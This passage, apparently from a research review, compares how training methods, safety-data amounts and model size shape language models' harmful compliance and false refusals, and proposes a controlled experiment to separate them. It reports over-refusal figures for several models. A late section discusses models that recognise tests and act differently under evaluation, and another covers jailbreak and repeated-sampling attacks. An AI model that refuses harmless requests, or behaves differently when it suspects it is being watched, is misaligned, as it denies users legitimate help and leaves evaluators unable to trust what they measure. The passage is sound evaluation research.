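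The Qwen models have very similar false refusal rates, but the Llama models' rates span more than 10 points, which is wider than the gap of less than 8 points between the two families' averages. The Llama models look even less uniform on OR-Bench, where Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and complied with 4.36% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and complied with 0.30%. So the "conservative" label that Al Hasan and Biswas give the Llama family doesn't fit the largest Llama model in the audit.

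Another pair of models in the audit supports their conclusion better. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter model by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so the model has the same size and pretraining as Alibaba's own chat version. On OR-Bench, the DeepSeek model complied with 15.69% of harmful prompts and Alibaba's with none, while both refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless ones. The later training must account for most of this gap, but it differed between the two companies in both method and data.

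Across all the models, the two error rates on OR-Bench were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), but Deniz and colleagues found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The pattern therefore depends on which models and prompts researchers choose. A weak correlation is compatible with the experiments in which more safety data lowered one error rate and raised the other, because released models also differ in how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Those differences can hide a trade-off caused by how readily the models refuse.

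Measured harmful compliance also depends on which AI judge scores the responses. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges and found that the models' false refusal rates correlated at 0.99 between them, but harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance on ToxiGen was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Differences in harmful compliance of a percentage point or less between model families could therefore come from the choice of judge.

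The audit's results may also reflect what the safety data contains. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, while several models gave more harmful answers to prompts about disability. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety data sets concentrate on the most prominent groups, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

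### Size across many developers

Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about how model size relates to safety. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in 6,300 conversations of up to seven turns. A model playing users with 32 different personalities tried to draw out violent, sexual or false content, and GPT-4o judged the results. The Llama 2 models produced the least harmful content but also refused the most. The Mistral and Phi-3 models were significantly less safe, and safety showed no trend with size.

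Jindal and colleagues tested only two sizes in each of three model families, plus GPT-4o, so they could have detected only a large effect of size. They attribute the differences between families to how much each developer prioritised safety. This is plausible, but Llama 2's high refusal rate suggests that part of its lead came from a general readiness to refuse. They also found that harm rose as conversations got longer, so a ranking based on single prompts might not hold in longer conversations.

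Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025), in *Code Red!*, did find a weak trend with model size. They gave 70 models 509 harmful programming requests, such as requests for malware, and used a classifier to sort the answers. Among the models of known size, larger ones gave fewer harmful answers without a warning (a correlation of −0.27) and refused more often (0.21). Size accounts for only about 7% of the variation between models in how often they gave harmful answers without a warning.

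Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may instead reflect the larger safety budgets of organisations that can afford to train very large models. The team left closed models of unknown size out of the correlations but expected them to strengthen the trend. However, some closed products had filters outside the model. One Google model's answers, for example, were sometimes cut off and replaced with a standard apology, which the team counted as harmless.

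The same study also compares models of roughly the same size. Versions that outside developers had fine-tuned on data with the refusals removed were generally more harmful than the original models. Perplexity's fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, by contrast, behaved much like Meta's. Behavior could also change between generations of a model family. Google's first Gemma models gave more harmful information than Gemma 2 and sometimes refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely did either and usually offered a harmless alternative.

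Size is also a poor predictor of how more recent open models respond to risky prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful requests from *HarmBench* into 59 languages. They also made harmless versions by replacing the harmful words, and put both harmful and harmless requests inside jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Harmful compliance, English | Harmful compliance, translated | Harmful compliance, jailbreak prompts | False refusals, no jailbreak | False refusals, inside jailbreak prompts |
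|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B (2025) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 31.8% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-70B (2025) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 30.9% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 31.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.0% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 4.6% | 16.8% |
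| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 26.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with far fewer harmful requests than Llama-3.3-70B, which is more than three times as large, but GPT-OSS-20B also refused almost a third of the harmless requests. The two Apertus models, released by a Swiss project in 2025, complied with jailbreak prompts about equally often, although one is almost nine times as large as the other. These examples show that larger models don't always comply less, but they don't isolate the effect of size.

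English results alone would have been misleading. Olmo-3.1 complied with none of the English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama did worst in English. The false refusal rates are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time. The judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, was another OpenAI model and may apply the same standard of harm as GPT-OSS-20B.

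### One model at several stages of training

Researchers can make a closer comparison using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Some developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, so the versions compared have the same size and pretraining.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), on 60 harmful prompts. The pretrained model rarely refused, but the SFT checkpoint refused nearly all the prompts, as did the checkpoints after DPO and reinforcement learning. The prompts were so easy that the later stages had almost no room to raise the rate. Suppressing the internal signals behind refusal removed more refusals after DPO than after SFT alone, so those signals did change somewhat. Labunets warns that the stages differ in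 objective, data and training history, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its next generation of models, gives safety scores after each training stage for the Think models, which reason before they answer, and the Instruct models, which do not. Higher scores are better.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
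| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO changed the score by at most about 3 points, and it lowered the score of the largest Instruct model. After SFT, the gap between the Think and Instruct lines was 24 to 27 points. Both lines were built by SFT on the same pretrained model, but with different data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7B Instruct model started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and then trained on another 2.2 million examples from different sources, without reasoning traces.

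The Think models also allow an unusually well-matched comparison of sizes, because Ai2 trained the 7B and 32B models on almost the same SFT examples. Their scores stayed within 2.4 points of each other at every stage in the table.

Ai2 later extended the reinforcement learning of Think 32B from 750 steps to as many as 2,300, and the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. This gain is harder to explain because the prompts for this stage covered mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. Some of the chat prompts may have been risky, or better reasoning may have helped the model apply what it had learned earlier.

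A single safety score can hide large changes in opposite directions. Ai2's score for Instruct 7B fell by only 2 points from the SFT checkpoint to the final model. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same two checkpoints on each of several sets of prompts separately.

| Test | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals, OR-Bench | 10.1% | 52.5% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 10.4% | 3.2% |
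| False refusals, harmless JailbreakBench prompts | 19.2% | 9.0% |
| Harmful compliance, translated WildGuard prompts | 5.6% | 15.1% |
| Harmful compliance, Aya multilingual prompts | 6.8% | 2.1% |

The OR-Bench results alone would suggest that the later stages made the model refuse far too much, but XSTest points to the opposite conclusion. Harmful compliance also rose on one set and fell on the other. The later stages clearly changed the model, but these figures don't support the general claim that DPO or reinforcement learning makes models more cautious.

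The data used at each stage can explain much of what looks like an effect of the method. Neuwinger and colleagues gave Apertus-8B another round of SFT and then DPO. On translated WildGuard prompts, SFT lowered harmful compliance from 10.5% to 2.3% but raised false refusals from 12.5% to 14.2%. DPO then lowered the two rates to 0.5% and 8.0%. Of the 58,272 pairs used for DPO, 53,184 taught the model to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal on a harmless prompt. One would expect those pairs to reduce false refusals, so the drop doesn't show that DPO itself is good at correcting over-refusal.

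### Recipes that combine several methods

Comparing "RLHF models" with "DPO models" requires sorting released models into those two groups. Llama 2 fits the first group fairly well because its reward models were trained on human preferences, but many newer models fit neither group.

Olmo 3 is a good example because Ai2 lists its training data in detail. The SFT data for Think 7B included about 90,000 safety prompts, or 4% of the total, and the DPO data included about 12,000, or 6%. The paper, *Olmo 3*, lists no safety prompts for the last stage, which used a variant of GRPO. Most of the safety examples were therefore in the SFT data, which the label "DPO model" would ignore. The label "RLHF model" would also be inaccurate, because the rewards came from automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction following, and from an AI judge for chat.

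Even Olmo 3's DPO stage was unusual. To improve reasoning, Ai2 generally took the preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, so nobody had to judge which answer was safer. Wang and colleagues found that always preferring a larger model's answer worked badly for safety, though their rejected answers came from the model being trained. DPO on pairs labelled for safety might have affected Olmo 3 quite differently.

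The developers of Apertus v1.5 used similar stages in a different order. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) describes the order as SFT, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, then DPO. The SFT data contained about 16,000 safety examples among 3.7 million conversations, or 0.4%. The 8B model then went through a further stage on 8,354 safety prompts, meant to align it with the project's charter. The 70B model did not, so comparing the two released models would mix the effect of size with that of the extra stage.

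Neuwinger and colleagues report that the 8B model's false refusals on OR-Bench rose from 3.6% after SFT to 83.2% in the released version. Reinforcement learning, DPO and the final safety stage all came between those two checkpoints. The safety stage is an obvious candidate for the cause, but we can't tell from these two figures alone which of the three was responsible.

Published recipes help researchers avoid some mistakes, such as assuming the two Apertus models differ only in size, but they don't make the models comparable. For example, Olmo 3 and Apertus v1.5 both used DPO, but the share of safety examples in SFT was about ten times as high for Olmo 3, and one recipe ran DPO before reinforcement learning while the other ran it after. Isolating one cause still requires a matched pair of models, like the one OpenAI trained for safe-completions.

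## How to design an experiment that separates the explanations

In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues crossed model size with training type, and later groups compared training methods on matched prompts. None also varied the amount of safety data, so no experiment has tested the three candidate explanations together. The design below is an untested proposal for doing so, and a team could reasonably change the model sizes and amounts of safety data.

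### The full design

The experiment tests all 60 combinations of four training methods, five amounts of safety data, and three model sizes. Each needs three runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), for a total of 180 runs.

The three models should come from one family, with the same pretraining text and no later tuning. Sizes of about 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters would work. Much smaller models write too many garbled replies to judge reliably.

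Each run uses 0, 250, 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 safety examples. Each example is a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. Half the prompts are harmful, and the label favors the safe answer. The other half only sound alarming, and the label favors the helpful answer. This mix stays constant so that the content of the data doesn't change as the amount grows. Every run also gets the same 50,000 general examples in the same format.

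Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns by SFT to imitate the preferred answers, both general and safety-related. This gives every model that has any safety data some safe behaviour to build on, because DPO may do nothing for a model that never refuses, as happened with Manacá. The team then makes four copies of the resulting checkpoint and trains each differently:

- **SFT only.** The copy keeps imitating the preferred answers for as many updates as the others get.
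- **DPO on fixed pairs.** The copy trains on the two answers supplied with each prompt, which people or other models wrote.
- **DPO on fresh pairs.** The copy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The cycle repeats for several rounds.
- **RLHF.** The copy writes answers to the same prompts, the same reward model scores them, and PPO trains on the scores.

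The experiment includes DPO twice because RLHF differs from ordinary DPO in both its loss and the source of its answers. DPO on fresh pairs keeps DPO's loss but gets its answers the way RLHF does. Suppose harmful compliance is 20% with fixed pairs, 7% with fresh pairs and 5% with RLHF. Then 13 points of the 15-point gap come from the source of the answers and 2 from the loss. If fresh pairs gave 18% instead, the loss would account for most of the gap. Xu and colleagues found something close to the first pattern.

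Switching from fixed to fresh pairs would also change the source of the labels, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this can matter more than which model wrote the responses. The experiment should therefore use the reward model to relabel the fixed pairs, ideally with a version that was not trained on them.

### What counts as the same data

RLHF takes prompts and DPO takes pairs, so they can't train on identical text, but the team can keep the number of labelled prompts equal. With 1,000 safety examples, SFT uses 1,000 preferred answers and DPO on fixed pairs uses 1,000 pairs. RLHF and DPO on fresh pairs use the same 1,000 pairs to train the reward model, then use the prompts to collect new answers.

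This only works if the reward model is trained on no more safety data than the run it is used for. A reward model trained on all 16,000 pairs would pass on information from them to a run that is supposed to use only 250. It would also spoil the test of Shi and colleagues' theory, in which RLHF's advantage is largest when pairs are scarce. The reward model should also be the same size in every run, unlike in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, where it grew with the language model.

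RLHF should get no extra prompts in the main experiment, although being able to add unlabelled prompts is one of its practical advantages. It will still train on more answers per prompt and use more computing power than SFT. The team should report these differences rather than try to remove them, because they are part of the method.

For a given seed, every smaller set of safety examples should be contained in the next larger one, so that the 250 examples are among the 1,000. Otherwise a lucky draw of examples could be mistaken for an effect of the amount of data.

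### Count and share

With 50,000 general examples in every run, increasing the number of safety examples from 250 to 16,000 also raises their share of the data from 0.5% to 24%. This matters because the share seems to have its own effect. When Menezes and colleagues raised the number of refusal examples to 1,539 but kept only 200 general ones, general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and false refusals nearly doubled, to 50%.

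They then held the refusal and helpful examples constant and varied only the amount of general data. False refusals fell from 32.4% when general data made up 10% of the mix to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. They tested 34 harmless prompts with one training run per mix, so these rates correspond to eleven, two and four refusals. The rise from two to four could easily be chance, but the fall from eleven to two is less likely to be.

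One extra combination could separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the training data. The team would train a model on 4,000 safety examples and 12,500 general ones, which gives the same 24% share as 16,000 with 50,000. If every run has the same number of updates, this model would see safety examples as often as the 16,000-example model does, but only a quarter as many different ones. If it behaves like the 16,000-example model, share (or repetition) matters most. If it behaves like the ordinary 4,000-example model, the number of different examples matters most.

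### Equal tuning and equal distance

A method can do worse than another because nobody found good settings for it. On Xu and colleagues' coding problems, PPO looked worse than no preference training until they changed several settings. The team should therefore try the same number of settings for each method at each size, perhaps eight, and choose among them by the same rule, using prompts kept out of the final test. That adds 96 trial runs, though they can be short.

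The rule for choosing each method's settings also affects the comparison. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to keep a model safe while developers fine-tune it for a task. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the most accurate version solved 67.8% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 3.2% of unsafe prompts, while the safest version solved 49.7% and gave harmful answers to 2.5%. Choosing by safety alone would therefore make the method's accuracy look 18 points lower than choosing by accuracy. For the proposed experiment, a sensible rule would be to choose the setting with the lowest harmful compliance among those that keep false refusals and general ability within fixed limits.

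Methods can also differ in how far they move the model. Using the same β doesn't guarantee the same KL divergence from the reference model, and SFT has no β. A method that looks safer may simply have moved the model further. To check this, the team should save checkpoints during each run and compare the methods at the same KL divergence from their shared starting checkpoint.

They should measure that distance on ordinary prompts. On harmful prompts, a large move may be exactly what the developer wants. If a model starts by refusing 1% of them and ends by refusing 99%, its KL divergence on those prompts must be at least

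0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5

whatever the method. The finished models need comparing as well, because reaching the same safety with less drift is a real advantage, and comparing only at equal distance would hide some of it.

### Cutting the cost

A *fractional design* runs only some of the combinations, chosen to preserve the main comparisons. The team could run all five amounts at 7B but only 250 and 4,000 at the other two sizes. That leaves nine of the fifteen pairings of size and amount, or 108 runs with all four methods and three seeds. If the cost of a run is proportional to model size, this cuts the total cost by about half, because the number of 32B runs falls from 60 to 24.

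The smaller design should keep all four methods in every remaining pairing of model size and safety-data amount. The four copies in each pairing then start from the same checkpoint, so random variation in the first training stage affects them equally. This design tests only two amounts of safety data at 1.5B and 32B, so it can't show the shape of the curve at those sizes or whether safety data stops helping earlier in large models than in small ones.

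The 72 runs saved leave room for the two rival explanations, which the main experiment holds fixed. Three side studies, each with 7B models, 4,000 safety examples, four methods and three seeds, would take 36 runs:

- The first is the test of count against share.
- The second changes the content by replacing the alarming but harmless half of the safety examples with more harmful prompts and refusals.
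- The third repeats the training on a pretrained model of similar size from another family.

The total is then 144 runs, not counting the tuning trials.

### The regression and what each explanation predicts

The team can estimate the main effects and interactions with one equation. Let p be the probability that a particular model gives harmful help in response to a particular prompt. Then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ + Mₘ + b·a + c·s + dₘ·a + eₘ·s + f·a·s + u + w + v

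Here m is the method, a is the amount of safety data (−2 for none, up to 2 for 16,000 examples) and s is the model size (−1, 0 or 1). SFT is the baseline, so M, d and e are zero for it. The constant μ is therefore the value for a 7B model trained by SFT with 1,000 safety examples. Mₘ is how much method m differs from SFT at that point, b is the effect of one step up in amount under SFT, and c is the effect of one step up in size.

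The other coefficients are interactions. dₘ measures how much the effect of the amount of data changes under method m. If RLHF's lead over DPO shrinks as data grows, d will be higher for RLHF than for DPO. eₘ measures how much the effect of model size changes under method m, and f measures whether extra data helps more in larger models. The last three terms, u, w and v, allow for chance differences between first-stage checkpoints, training runs and prompts.

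The step from no safety data to 250 examples introduces safety data, whereas each later step quadruples the amount. The team should therefore check the result by estimating the effect of each amount separately, which is possible with the 7B models.

An interaction may be strong in percentage points and almost absent in log-odds, as in Pal's comparison of plain and disguised requests. The results should include both, because a developer estimating how many harmful answers to expect needs the percentages, while someone studying how the factors combine may prefer the log-odds.

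The team should also fit the same equation to false refusals, to see whether a method made the models better at telling risky prompts from safe ones or just more likely to refuse.

| Explanation | Result it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | The four copies of one checkpoint differ, at most sizes and amounts | They differ no more than two seeds of one method |
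| Amount of safety data | Harmful compliance keeps falling from 250 to 16,000 examples under every method | The rate is flat above 250, or rises |
| Model size | Rates change steadily with size, given the same method and amount | The sizes match once garbled replies are set aside |
| Content of the safety data | Removing the harmless half changes the rates, especially false refusals, with the count still at 4,000 | The two mixes give the same rates |
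| Starting model | The second family ends up with different rates after the same training | The families converge |

More than one explanation can be true, so the size of each effect matters as much as whether it exists. If the second model family differs from the first by 20 points while the training methods differ by 2, the starting model explains more, even if both differences are real.

Four methods form six pairs, and comparing each pair on five sets of test prompts gives 30 comparisons. If the methods didn't differ, about 1.5 of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison a team could have made, so that nobody can pick out a convenient few. The team should also publish its main comparisons in advance, as Canale did in his study of training effort.

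A failure to find a difference isn't evidence that two methods are equal, because the test may have been too weak. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. It also compares two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero, to check for false alarms. Both ideas would apply here. The team might decide to count methods within 3 points of each other as equivalent, then check whether the whole margin of error around the measured difference lies inside that range.

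### The test prompts

No single set of prompts can cover all the ways a model might fail. The experiment needs five, with about 1,000 prompts in each.

| Prompt set | What it contains | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | Direct requests for harmful help | Harmful compliance |
| Disguised | Harmful requests inside fixed, already published disguises | Harmful compliance under jailbreak prompts |
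| Alarming but harmless | Requests like the one for Christmas Crack, many with a similarly worded harmful twin | False refusals where they are likeliest |
| Ordinary | Everyday requests | False refusals in normal use, and quality of answers |
| New topics | Harmful and harmless requests on topics kept out of all training data | Whether the training carries over |

The set of disguised requests will probably be the most informative, because even a small amount of SFT can bring compliance with direct requests close to zero. The direct requests would then show little difference between the methods.

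Researchers should read the prompts first. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found some that asked for nothing objectionable, such as tips for using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous by the published labels.

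The experiment should also report results separately for each prompt set, because the choice of prompts can reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers on one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' prompt sets and more on another.

### How many prompts, and why seeds matter

Suppose one method has a true harmful compliance rate of 10% and another 15%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of prompts needed for each method is then

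n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Because the difference is squared, smaller gaps take many more prompts to detect. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 prompts per method, but telling 10% from 12% takes more than 3,800. Pal used 400 prompts per test, which is enough to reliably detect a rise from 10% only if the rate reaches about 17%.

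The formula assumes that each method gets different prompts. If both get the same ones, much of the noise cancels out, because the models will often comply with the same prompts. Suppose that out of every 100 prompts, both models comply with 7, only the worse one with 8, and only the better one with 3. The rates are still 15% and 10%, but the comparison depends only on the 11 prompts where the models disagree. The formula then uses 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075 instead of 0.2175, which gives about 340 shared prompts. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons for language models generally.

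Prompts also have to be independent. If 680 prompts consist of 68 requests, each disguised in ten ways, a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse several others. If responses to versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 680 prompts would carry about as much information as 124 unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an estimate that typical evaluations understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%. If the understatement is 50%, the true standard error is twice the reported one.

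Testing on more prompts can't make up for having only one training run per method. If harmful compliance varies between seeds of the same method with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, from seed variation alone. A 5-point gap is less than two standard errors, so it wouldn't pass the usual significance test even with a million prompts. With three seeds per method, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

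A factorial design helps further because each run counts towards several comparisons. In the full version, every method has 45 runs across the sizes and amounts, so the standard error from seeds is about 0.4 points for the average difference between two methods. Estimates for interactions and single combinations are much less certain.

### Errors by the judge

An AI judge will have to label most of the answers. Two numbers describe its mistakes: its *sensitivity*, the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels harmful. The rate that researchers observe is

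observed = sensitivity × true + false-positive rate × (1 − true)

If a model's true harmful compliance is 5%, the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its false-positive rate is 12%, then

observed = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.114 = 15.9%

The model looks more than three times as harmful as it is, and most of the answers labelled harmful are safe. The 12% figure comes from the published validation of the style of judge that Pal used. He notes that the rate was probably lower on his own data, because plain refusals are easy to label. But even a false-positive rate of 1.8% could explain all the harmful compliance he recorded for his safest models on plain requests.

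Judge error also makes real differences harder to detect. A model with a true rate of 10% would have an observed rate of 19.8%, so a 5-point gap would shrink to 3.9 points and the measurements would be noisier. Without pairing, the number of prompts needed to tell the two models apart rises from about 430 per model to about 1,500.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

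true = (observed − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, that gives (0.159 − 0.12) / 0.78 = 5%. But a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If the judge's false-positive rate on this model were 10%, the observed rate would be 14%, and a team that assumed 12% would estimate the true rate at 2.6%, about half the correct value.

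Each model also needs its own correction for the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both comply with exactly half of the harmful requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured compliance rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge's error rates differ between the systems. It catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while for the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

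Training methods could easily produce such a difference. SFT tends to teach short stock refusals, while Janiak and colleagues' DPO model wrote longer answers, which may be harder to judge. People should therefore check a sample of answers from each method at each size without knowing which model wrote them. About 190 safe answers would be enough to estimate a false-positive rate of 2% to within 2 percentage points. Several people should label each answer, because Egida's reviewers agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time.

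Searching for refusal phrases takes fewer resources but also misclassifies some answers. In the final test of Manacá, this method classified six of 218 answers to harmful prompts as non-refusals. Menezes and colleagues read all six and found that four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was a real failure.

In a separate quality test, the project's AI judge, a Claude model, gave no score on two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer. The average therefore covered four questions instead of six, with no warning, and the same thing had happened in all eight of the project's earlier reports. Researchers should count unscored answers and have people label them, since they may well be the most harmful ones.

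### Safety scores and refusal scores

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported that two common ways of measuring safety can give conflicting results for the same model. They fine-tuned four small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on ordinary data and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. One judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers as harmful or not, and another labelled them as compliance or refusal.

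After training on general instructions, the models generally had a higher compliance rate than harm rate, because some answers engaged with the request without being harmful. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Over five passes through the data, its answers became less harmful according to one judge and more compliant according to the other. The measures agreed better for the larger models, possibly because their answers were more coherent.

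Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety prompts incoherently, with little more than a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. After such training, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B had a harm rate of 49%, up from 27%, but most of the rise may come from Llama Guard mislabelling such replies.

The proposed experiment should label each response as a refusal, safe help, harmful help or incoherent. Counting only refusals would favour SFT if SFT teaches models to refuse flatly while RLHF teaches them to give safe advice. The two kinds of score also agree less in small models, so a study that used only one could mistake a measurement problem for an effect of model size.

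### When rates can be compared

Two harmful compliance rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that compared a success rate of 89% for one attack with 31% for another. The researchers drew 392 answers to each prompt for the first attack and selected the one that looked most harmful, but used a single answer for the second. A model that complies with a prompt just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 392.

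Sending a model the same prompt many times can look like a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B-Chat a set of supposedly harmful prompts, undisguised, 50 times each at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak method in the original study reached 88%, though with a different judge.

The rate of harmful single answers doesn't show how those answers are spread over prompts. A model that always complies with 10% of harmful prompts and never with the rest has the same 10% rate as a model that complies with every harmful prompt 10% of the time. But if an attacker can try each prompt ten times, the first model still fails on 10% of prompts, while the second fails at least once on about 65%. Training methods that leave a model's answers more varied could produce the second pattern.

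Every model should get the same system prompt, length limit, randomness setting and number of tries. The main result would be the average over single answers. A second figure, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten tries, would show how well each model withstands repeated attempts.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results may not predict ordinary use if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

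In the LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) separates a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to behave the same way regardless. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

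The models in the proposed experiment would be much weaker than Mythos 5.2, so test recognition should be a smaller problem, but it could still distort the comparison between model sizes. Canale cites evidence that larger models are better at telling tests from real use, though the models compared differed in more than size. If a 32B model recognises a standard safety prompt and a 1.5B model doesn't, some of the larger model's apparent safety may disappear outside the test.

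To check, the team could write a few hundred of the requests twice, once as a bare question like those in public test sets and once inside a realistic conversation with names, files and earlier messages. If only the larger models comply with harmful requests more often in the realistic version, that would be a warning sign but not proof, because the added context could also make the harm harder to recognize. Testing harmless requests in the same two versions would help show how much the context alone changes the responses.

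### What a cheaper study could settle

A team limited to 24 runs should drop the comparison of model sizes. It could train 7B models with each of the four methods on either 250 or 4,000 safety examples, using three seeds for each combination. These runs would still show how much of any gap between DPO and RLHF comes from the source of the answers, a factor that published comparisons have rarely isolated.

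With 1,000 shared prompts, and results that vary between seeds as much as in the example above, such a study could detect an average difference between two methods of about 5 points. It could also detect whether RLHF's lead shrinks as the amount of safety data grows, but only if the lead changes by about 8 points or more. For example, it would probably detect a drop from 15 points with 250 examples to 5 points with 4,000, but probably not a drop from 6 points to 3.

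Twelve runs, all with 4,000 examples, would be enough to find a large difference between the methods at that amount, but they would not show how the methods compare when data is scarce.

Researchers with no budget for training could still measure the judge's error rate on different models. They could take public models that differ in training method, collect answers to the same prompts, and have people label about 200 answers from each model without knowing their source, then compare those labels with the judge's. If the judge's false-positive rate were 2% for one model and 8% for another, a published gap of 6 points between them might be entirely judge error.
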